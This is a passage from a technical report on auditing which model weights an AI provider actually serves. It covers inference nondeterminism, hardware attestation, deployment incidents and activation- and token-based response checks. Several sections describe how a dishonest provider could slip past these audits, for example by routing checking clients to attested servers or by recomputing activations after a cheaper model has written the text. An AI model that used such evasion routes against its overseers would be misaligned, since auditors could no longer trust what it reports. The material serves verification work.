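2. During training, the provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. It saves the weights and intermediate results at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
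3. After training, the customer picks some of the blocks at random.
4. A TEE on the provider's side checks the saved data against the hashes and recomputes the chosen blocks. It reports whether the results agree, allowing for small rounding differences.

Each block starts with the weights the previous block ended with, so the hashes form a chain from the base model to the finished one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds a similar chain for adapters, but uses cryptographic proofs instead of recomputing samples. Each hash in that chain also covers the latest adapter update.

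As with spot checks on a Merkle tree, the customer can easily miss tampering confined to a few blocks. A customer who checked 10 of 1,000 blocks would have about a 65% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them. But in one configuration for Llama 3.1 8B, a provider that altered 10% of the weights at a single step would go undetected half the time even if the customer checked half the blocks. The record-keeping made training 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights, depending on the size of the blocks.

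For an audit, the base model's hash would have to match the one the auditor recorded. The chain could then document the training that turned the audited model into the deployed one, and help a regulator decide whether a small change needs a new audit. AFTUNE does not test whether the fine-tuned model is still safe. If the provider later quantises the fine-tuned model, the chain will not cover the file that servers load unless someone also records the conversion.

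## Why identical weights can give different answers

The same prompt can produce different answers even when every conversion is documented and the servers have loaded the right weights. Some of the variation comes from rounding in the arithmetic, and some from the software and settings around the model.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the values it can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

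(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In 16-bit formats, the order of addition can change a sum even when the numbers are small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes earlier in the sum, rounding removes each small number in turn and the total stays at 1.

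A language model's calculations consist largely of sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many cores and then combines the partial results. The program that does this for one operation is called a kernel. The inference engine chooses among several kernels based on the size of the job, which depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a different order when the server is busy.

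At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token. At a temperature of 0, the engine always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answer should be the same every time. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at the 280th step of an answer, where one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it.

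Near-ties are common enough to matter. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that at about 1% of positions, the most likely token was at most 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up. If rounding flips any given token with probability p, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

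With p = 0.2% and 500 tokens, the formula gives 63%. It treats every token as independent, and Cooper and colleagues found that its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. It argues that a common explanation, that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and answering a prompt rarely involves operations that depend on which core finishes first.

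The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, while giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. For matrix multiplication, it used a single kernel configuration for every batch size, which made the operation about 20% slower. For attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, engines often split a long text into however many pieces will keep the cores busy. The new kernel fixes the length of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always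 become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. The company then improved the attention kernel, which cut the time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software.

Later work mostly supports this explanation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical bits from repeated runs with the same chip type, software and batch size. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were some integer-quantised models whose kernels added partial sums in whatever order the cores finished. Qi and colleagues found another exception on Nvidia's H100 chip, where one attention library gave different answers on repeated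 runs even with a single request in the batch. An auditor should therefore check that a provider's setup gives repeatable results before relying on it.

The effect on results is usually small. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that varying only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. In a test by Qi and colleagues, varying only the other requests in the batch changed 2 of 188 function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Two changes in 188 would hardly affect an average score, but even one different command may make an agent act quite differently.

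### Batch-invariant modes in 2026

The open-source inference engines vLLM and SGLang both offer a batch-invariant mode, but the operator has to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as in beta and lists the models on which it has been validated. According to *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's mode also fixes the seed for random choices, so answers are repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

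Both modes can be slow. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four H100 chips and found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings, depending on the load. vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long.

Most of this slowdown seems avoidable. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones are used. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. BlockLock keeps the shape of the batch fixed and had less than half the latency of vLLM's mode. It can also protect only selected requests, but a provider that did this for an auditor would know which requests were the auditor's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, with minimal overhead.

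### Different chips

Batch-invariant kernels generally make answers repeatable only between chips of the same type. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models with the same weights, prompts and software on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 chips. At temperature 0, the answer text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems in each benchmark. The software uses different kernels for each chip, and the matrix-multiplication units round differently from one chip generation to the next.

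Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid the matrix units and always add in the same order. With these kernels, the three chips disagreed on only one problem across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But the matrix units are the fastest part of a modern AI chip, so a large provider would probably be reluctant to give them up.

The same weights can produce different text but similar average scores. Yuan and colleagues varied the chip type, the number of chips and the batch size. Across the 12 setups, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics competition, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems. An auditor can therefore expect fairly stable averages from a large test. Hashing the answers and expecting the hashes to match later would not work, and any comparison of answers has to allow for numerical noise.

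CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows that identical weight files can behave differently on different hardware in ways that matter for security. An audit should therefore use the same type of chip and the same software as the public service. Some providers use several types of chip. Claude, for example, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), so an auditor would need to run at least a short set of tests on each.

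### What else shapes a response

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes how three changes outside the weights made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users would not have to wait as long.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
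- A new line in the system prompt told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. After weeks of internal testing had found no problem, a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

Customers who used the same models through the API were not affected, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed all three.

The chat template can change a prompt even when the template file stays the same. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on the two days, and the effect at first looked like a difference between chips. The template's hash would have matched on both days, so an auditor should also save the complete text the model receives.

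Sampling settings control how the engine chooses among likely tokens. Temperature sets how often it picks less likely ones, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. When users complained about copies of the open Kimi models hosted by other companies, the developer, Moonshot AI, traced many of the complaints to wrong settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that were harder to explain.

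Tool use can also make identical weights give different answers. Willison notes that models learn particular conventions for calling tools and can break if a host gets these slightly wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, which gave very different tool-calling results from Moonshot's own service. Even with the right conventions, a search tool may return different pages on different days.

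A context limit determines how much of a long conversation reaches the model. A safety filter can block a prompt before it reaches the model or withhold the model's answer. An auditor who tests with the filter on measures the filter and the model together, and the result may not hold if the provider later relaxes the filter.

Routing can involve other models. A vLLM feature released in June 2026 sends a prompt to a panel of models, uses another model to compare their answers, and combines them into one. An auditor would need the hash of every model and a record of which ones contributed to each answer.

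### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed three overlapping infrastructure bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The routing bug began on 5 August, when the system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, so a user's chance of getting a bad answer depended partly on where they bought access.

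A separate error on 25 August affected Anthropic's TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not give the share of requests affected.

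The remaining bug came from rounding. Since at least December 2024, different steps of the calculation on TPUs had been running at 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The steps sometimes ranked different tokens as most likely, and the system then dropped the most likely token. After fixing the mismatch, Anthropic removed its workaround for the dropped tokens in late August. Removing it exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

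Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. The evaluations were also noisy, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

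Checking the hash of the weights would not have revealed the strange characters or the faulty shortcut. It would have revealed the routing bug only if the long-conversation servers held different weights, and Anthropic does not specify whether they did. Outside auditors would probably have missed the bugs too if they had tested only before release, or with a few hundred prompts. At a rate of 0.8%, about 4 of 500 requests would have gone to the wrong server.

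### What an audit record has to fix

Cankaya lists what is needed to reproduce a model's calculations bit for bit: the chip type, the deployed weights, how they are divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. An audit record must also include the settings and text that determine what the model is asked to do.

| Item | What to record | Can it be hashed? |
|---|---|---|
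| System prompt, chat template and tool definitions | The files, and the complete text sent to the model in each test | Yes |
| Sampling settings, reasoning effort and context limit | Every value, including defaults and the random seed | Yes, as a settings file |
| Inference software | The engine, libraries, compiler and any custom kernels | Yes, as program files |
| Safety filters | Their rules and thresholds, and the weights of any filter that is itself a model | Yes |
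| Routing | The rules, and the model that answered each test | The rules in advance, the choices only as a log |
| Search results and other tool outputs | A copy of what the model received | Only after the test |
| Batch size | The number of requests at each step | Only as a log |
| Chips | The type and number, and how the weights are divided among them | Only the description |

The exact software version matters. Cankaya found identical results on A100 chips with versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, but the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between version 11.8 and an early version 12. The record doesn't need each chip's serial number, because different A100 cards gave identical results.

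The batch size matters only if someone wants to reproduce responses exactly, and recording it takes one number per step. A provider that uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't need to record it.

Hashing a settings file that lists eight H100s makes later changes to the file detectable, but the provider could still run the model on other chips. Confirming which chips are in use requires inspection or attestation, as does confirming which weights are in memory.

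## Hardware attestation of the weights a server loads

Attestation lets someone outside the provider check a server without visiting it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory. Intel, AMD and Amazon offer TEEs that can hold an entire virtual machine, and the protection can extend to the chips that run the model if they are certain Nvidia GPUs.

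### How a TEE proves what it started

The details vary between manufacturers, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The provider builds the software for the TEE and publishes the source code, along with the hashes that a correct build should produce.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, from the firmware up to the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's settings. These hashes are the measurement.
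3. The hardware stores the measurement in special registers.
4. The software in the TEE creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public.
5. A client, meaning the user's program, sends a random number called a nonce. The hardware signs a report that contains the registers, the public key and the nonce. Software can't extract the key that the hardware signs with.
6. The client checks the report. If everything is in order, it encrypts its prompt so that only the software in that TEE can read it.

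Software can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only add to it, and the hardware then computes

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component)).

The register uses the same construction as the hash chain for a custody log, so someone who loads an altered program can't return the register to the approved value afterwards.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a client program that makes these checks for customers of Cohere, an AI company. Before it sends a prompt, the program confirms that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches an approved one, that the public key belongs to this TEE, and that the report is recent. It also has an Nvidia service check the GPU's firmware. If anything is wrong, it refuses to connect. On AMD processors, the approved values cover five registers:

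| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| 4 | The kernel and the programs that start it |
| 5 | The division of the disk into partitions |
| 8 | The deployment's configuration, including which programs may run |
| 9 | The kernel's settings and its temporary start-up files |
| 11 | The parts of the operating system image |

The nonce prevents a server from presenting an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a TEE system that Meta built for WhatsApp's AI features. The system's reports originally had no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch.

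A client also needs to know what code the approved measurement represents. If the provider compiles the program, the compiled file could contain something that is not in the published source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests that the other parties compile the same source and compare their file with the provider's. This serves the same purpose as the trusted build of a voting machine's software, and it works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that it gives the same bytes every time. Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them when Trail of Bits wrote.

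### Weights arrive after the measurement

The measurement describes the machine as it started. The inference engine loads the weights later, reading hundreds of gigabytes from disk. Nothing in the table above is specific to the weights, so a basic attestation doesn't show which ones the engine loads.

Trail of Bits found a similar gap in WhatsApp's system, which loaded some configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run other code inside the TEE, and clients would still have accepted the attestation report. Meta now restricts what those files can contain.

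One solution is to build the weights into the image that the hardware measures, but the provider then needs a separate image for every model. Another is to check a signature on the weight files after downloading them. Tinfoil objects that whoever controls the machine outside the TEE could alter the disk after the check but before the engine reads it.

### How Modelwrap checks every read

Tinfoil's own solution is Modelwrap, the tool that packs the weights into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over it. The root hash then becomes part of the attestation:

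1. Tinfoil writes the root hash into the kernel's start-up settings.
2. The hardware measures those settings along with the rest of the software, so the attestation now depends on the root hash.
3. When the engine asks for a block of weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root.
4. If the result agrees with the root hash in the settings, the engine gets the block. Otherwise it gets a read error.

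The attestation thus covers both the expected hash and the program that enforces it, even though the weights are still on disk when the hardware takes the measurement. The kernel does the checking, so the engine needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity this way since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

Anyone can recompute the root hash of an open model and compare it with the one in the attestation. For a secret model, an auditor could compute the root hash from the files it tested and publish it. If the provider converts the weights before serving them, the auditor has to compute the hash from the converted files. If a user's client then finds the auditor's root hash in an attestation, the user has good evidence that the server loaded the audited weights, which a hash of a stored file can't provide.

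Tinfoil measured the cost on three models. The last column applies its figure of about 0.8% to each size.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image and tree | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds | 4 MB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds | 1.5 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds | 4.4 GB |

The larger drawback is slower loading. When the server first reads all the weights from a fast disk, the checks make loading take about 80% longer, so a ten-minute load would take 18 minutes. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further checks and the model runs at full speed. The delay would hardly matter to a provider that restarts its servers once a week, but it might matter to one that adds servers whenever demand rises.

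### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Preventing theft is another reason for companies with secret weights to use TEEs. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design, the weights are encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the hardware and software have passed attestation.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar design, which the company developed alongside its report with Pattern Labs. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small program called the loader, which runs on a separate virtual machine, decrypts weights and prompts, passes them to the accelerator (the GPU or other AI chip) and encrypts the results. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review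 the code. A security chip measures the loader as it starts, and a key server checks the measurement before releasing the decryption keys.

Anthropic calls this early research and does not promise a product. Some accelerators don't fully support confidential computing, so for now the design relies on Anthropic's cloud providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic's report with Pattern Labs also does not cover the connections between accelerators, which a model needs if it is too large for one chip.

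The design would protect weights from theft, but it would not prove to an auditor which weights are running. The loader is deliberately built to work with any model, so its measurement stays the same when Anthropic loads a different one. Encryption doesn't solve this, because a provider that holds the key can encrypt any weights. To provide that proof, the loader would also have to hash the weights it decrypts and include the result in a signed report, or accept only weights with a root hash that is part of its measured settings. Either change seems small compared with building the rest of the system.

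Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. An auditor in that position could refuse to release the key for a copy of the weights it had not tested. But the provider made the weights and may have unencrypted copies, which it could run on other machines without a key.

### Tying an audit score to later responses

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues propose using TEEs for the audit as well as the service. Their protocol has three parts, each in a freshly started TEE:

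1. **Preparation.** A provider that needs a smaller copy has a TEE quantise the model and sign the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit.** The provider sends the model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. Each side encrypts its files so that the other can't read them. The TEE hashes everything, runs the tests in a sandbox (a restricted area that keeps them from tampering with the rest of the TEE) and publishes the score with an attestation.
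3. **Service.** Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The provider then loads the model. If its hash differs from the attested one, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, the user gets each response with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The last part solves the problem of late-arriving weights much as Modelwrap does, by including the check in the measured software. The check would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version. A user who gets a harmful answer could take the signed statement to a regulator as proof that an audited model produced it.

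The audit pseudocode needs correcting before anyone implements it. The signed data includes the hashes of the model and the tests but not the score, although the text describes the attestation as binding all three. If the hardware doesn't sign the score, someone could publish a different score alongside a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPU support, and used it to run a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They sent 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. For comparison, they ran the same four-bit copy without a TEE, once on the same number of processor cores and once on a machine with the same hourly price. They also ran a 16-bit copy on a GPU.

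| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because the enclave needed a larger machine and could not use all of it. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead relative to a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure is for a processor without a TEE. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take seven and a half hours.

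Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the lower precision and a smaller context size, not to the TEE. They attribute the small differences among the first three rows to random sampling.

These overheads are a poor guide to current hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and Pour Demain later tested GLM-5.1, a model nearly a hundred times larger, on secure hardware that slowed normal use by only about 7%. A harder problem is that the protocol starts a fresh TEE for every user session so that nothing from one conversation can leak into the next. Loading a large model for every session would take far too long, so a large provider would have to keep the weights loaded and clear only the users' data between sessions.

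### Hashing weights on the GPU

Modelwrap hashes the weights on the CPU and does not check them again after they are copied to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that someone with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection to the GPU, could change the weights after the check and before the model uses them. A TEE that includes the GPU and encrypts the connection makes this much harder, but not every accelerator has one.

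Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the weights on the GPU, where the model uses them. The GPU splits the weights into pieces, hashes many pieces at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. If a model is spread over several GPUs, each one hashes its own share. After a small update, only the affected branches need rehashing.

They say this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible. A high-end GPU can read about 3 terabytes of its own memory per second, so reading 100 gigabytes takes about a thirtieth of a second, although hashing adds to that. Moving the same weights to the GPU at 32 gigabytes per second takes about three seconds. Gan and Ghodsi had already measured large speed-ups from hashing models on GPUs.

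If checking is this fast, a provider can repeat it while the model is running, as one of the paper's examples does every 30 seconds. The bytes in GPU memory will often be in a different order from those in the file, so the first hash on the GPU may not match the auditor's record. A measured loader could solve this by checking the file, arranging the weights and then hashing them in their new order to get a reference value for later checks.

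For an auditor, the main weakness is the lack of attestation. According to Spoczynski and Melara, fast hashing is available now, but hardware attestation and tamper protection depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a TEE to other devices. Until a TEE protects the hashing program, a dishonest provider could replace it with one that always returns the expected hash.

### What can change after loading

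The weights in memory can change by accident when a hardware fault flips a single bit, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin every answer that uses that weight. Server memory usually corrects single flipped bits, and a repeated hash on the GPU would detect the rest.

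The inference engine may also replace weights by design. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the open-source engine SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights. Such functions are useful in training, where servers need new weights frequently. But dm-verity checks only what the engine reads from the protected disk, so it would not detect weights that arrive over the network or an adapter loaded from another disk. The auditor must confirm that the measured settings turn these functions off and that the engine can load weights only from the protected disk.

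Debug modes are a further risk because they let someone outside the TEE observe the software inside it and, in some cases, alter it. A genuine signature from a TEE in debug mode is therefore almost no evidence of which weights it is using now. Developers need these modes for testing and can easily leave one on when a server goes into use. Cohere's attestations show whether debugging is on for the processor and for the GPU, and both fields should read "disabled".

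### The incidents at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026, two companies that sell TEE-based inference disclosed security incidents. One was NEAR AI, whose *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an outsider exploited a flaw in SGLang, which the company ran inside its TEEs, and could have observed users' requests on one server, including confidential ones. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software running inside the TEE.

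An attestation from that server would presumably have looked normal, because the flaw was in the approved software. NEAR AI does not report any change to the weights, but someone who can run code next to a model may be able to alter it, and a measurement taken at start-up would not show the change.

Miller writes that the affected server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and comments that "a TEE only helps if it's used". The incident was discovered after researchers tested how inference providers handle private data. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three of them. Phala was apparently one of the three, according to Miller.

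Both incidents concerned users' privacy, but an auditor of weights relies on the same protections. NEAR AI's server ran approved but flawed software, while Phala's lacked the protection customers were paying for. A strict client can reject a server in a bypass mode if the attestation shows the mode, but it cannot reject a server for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### What an auditor still has to trust

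Attestation depends on the chip maker keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who obtained the key could forge attestations for any software and any weights. The chip maker also has to be independent of the provider, and it is not always. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for running language models in widely available TEEs, questions the guarantees of Apple's Private Cloud Compute because Apple both operates the service and makes the chips that produce its attestations. The same doubt would apply to any company that serves its own models on its own chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which one to trust, but a break in any one of them could leak the weights.

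*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that people who control a server and have physical access to it can defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD TEEs. Cloud customers often accept this risk because they trust the cloud company's physical security. In an audit, however, the provider is the party under suspicion, and it may own the building. The auditor would therefore want an independent company to run the data centre, or at least a way to detect whether anyone has opened the servers.

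Someone also has to review the measured code. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents a format for stating which software may unlock a set of weights. It warns that an approved measurement does not show that the software is safe. An approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function after attestation. The format also requires servers to renew their permission regularly and to stop serving if it lapses, so an auditor could use it to retire software found to be flawed. The published demonstration has so far used made-up attestations and no real weights.

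Trail of Bits's review of WhatsApp's system identified 28 issues, eight of them severe. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Smaller providers have had much less scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and volunteers have done the other reviews. One group had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July and flagged part of the weakness months before the incident, but missed the rest.

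### Whether all traffic goes to attested machines

An attestation describes one machine. A provider could run ten attested servers with the audited weights and a thousand others with a model that is cheaper to run, and every attestation it produced would be genuine. Cohere warns customers that the attestation details in its app do not prove which machine served a particular request. Its client program gives better evidence because it encrypts each prompt for a TEE it has just checked.

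That protects people who use such a client, but an auditor wants to know whether every user gets the audited weights. Test connections can't show this, because a client that requests an attestation reveals that it is checking. The provider could send those clients to the attested servers and everyone else to cheaper ones. This would be much harder if every copy of the provider's app checked automatically, but the provider usually writes the app, so someone would have to audit that too.

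The software in an attested machine's TEE could also decrypt a prompt, send it to a model elsewhere and return that model's answer as if it came from the attested one. The auditor has to confirm from the measured code that it can't do this. OpenRouter is now checking network paths for providers that may be forwarding requests to third parties, and an auditor inside the provider could do the same.

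Signed responses, as in *Attestable Audits*, seem the most promising remedy. If every response comes with a signed statement by default, the provider can't tell which users will later show theirs to an auditor. The auditor could collect responses from randomly chosen users and check for missing or invalid statements. If 1% of responses came from unattested machines, the chance that a random sample of 300 would miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hardware would not have to sign each response, since the software in the TEE could sign with a key that the hardware had already attested. If the software signed only hashes of the prompt and response, users could hand over the statements without revealing their conversations.

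## Checking responses by recomputation and statistical tests

An auditor who holds the audited weights can check a response without relying on the provider's hardware by running the same request through the weights and comparing the results, much as an examiner re-hashes a disk image on arrival. If the hash of the auditor's copy matches the one in the audit record, close agreement between the results links the audited file to that response. The auditor can't require an exact match because rounding varies with the chip and the batch size, so each method needs a way to distinguish rounding differences from those caused by a different model.

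Checking a response takes less computing than writing it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in one pass, whereas a model has to write one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

### Comparing internal values

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them, which take up about 8 kilobytes per token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to about 8 bytes per token:

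1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 activations with the largest magnitude, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.
2. It computes a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points, and stores the coefficients with the response. This takes 258 bytes.
3. The checker reruns the text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and uses the curve to look up the provider's value at each of those positions.
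4. The checker compares the two sets of values.

A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models, a response fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 units on average, or by a median of more than 8.

At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs on different chips and with different attention software. At least 125 differed when another model had written the text, and at least 67 differed when the model had a hidden instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed substitutions in these tests, but they warn that small fine-tuning changes are harder to detect and that eight-bit copies differ only slightly from 16-bit ones.

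Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR is more sensitive to quantisation. The provider and the checker use a shared random matrix to compress the activations into a few numbers, and the checker measures the distance between the two results. It sets the threshold from honest runs. Two tokens were enough to separate a four-bit copy of Qwen3-30B from the original almost perfectly. An eight-bit cache was harder to detect, and the storage needed for near-perfect detection depended on the chips:

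| Chips used by provider and checker | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Different types | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

Both methods have the same loophole. A provider could generate the response with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the audited model once to get the right activations. The activations would pass even though the audited model did not generate the text. This matters for a safety audit because any harm would come from the text.

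### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. At temperatures above 0, many inference engines add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. A random seed determines gᵢ, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. This leaves the provider very little freedom. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

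When the provider's token doesn't match the checker's, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own. If the checker's token has a total of 24.6 and the provider's has 24.5, the gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 5 would be suspicious. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. The only extra data the provider has to store is the seed.

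The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B. Each figure is roughly the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered setup looks worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
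| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

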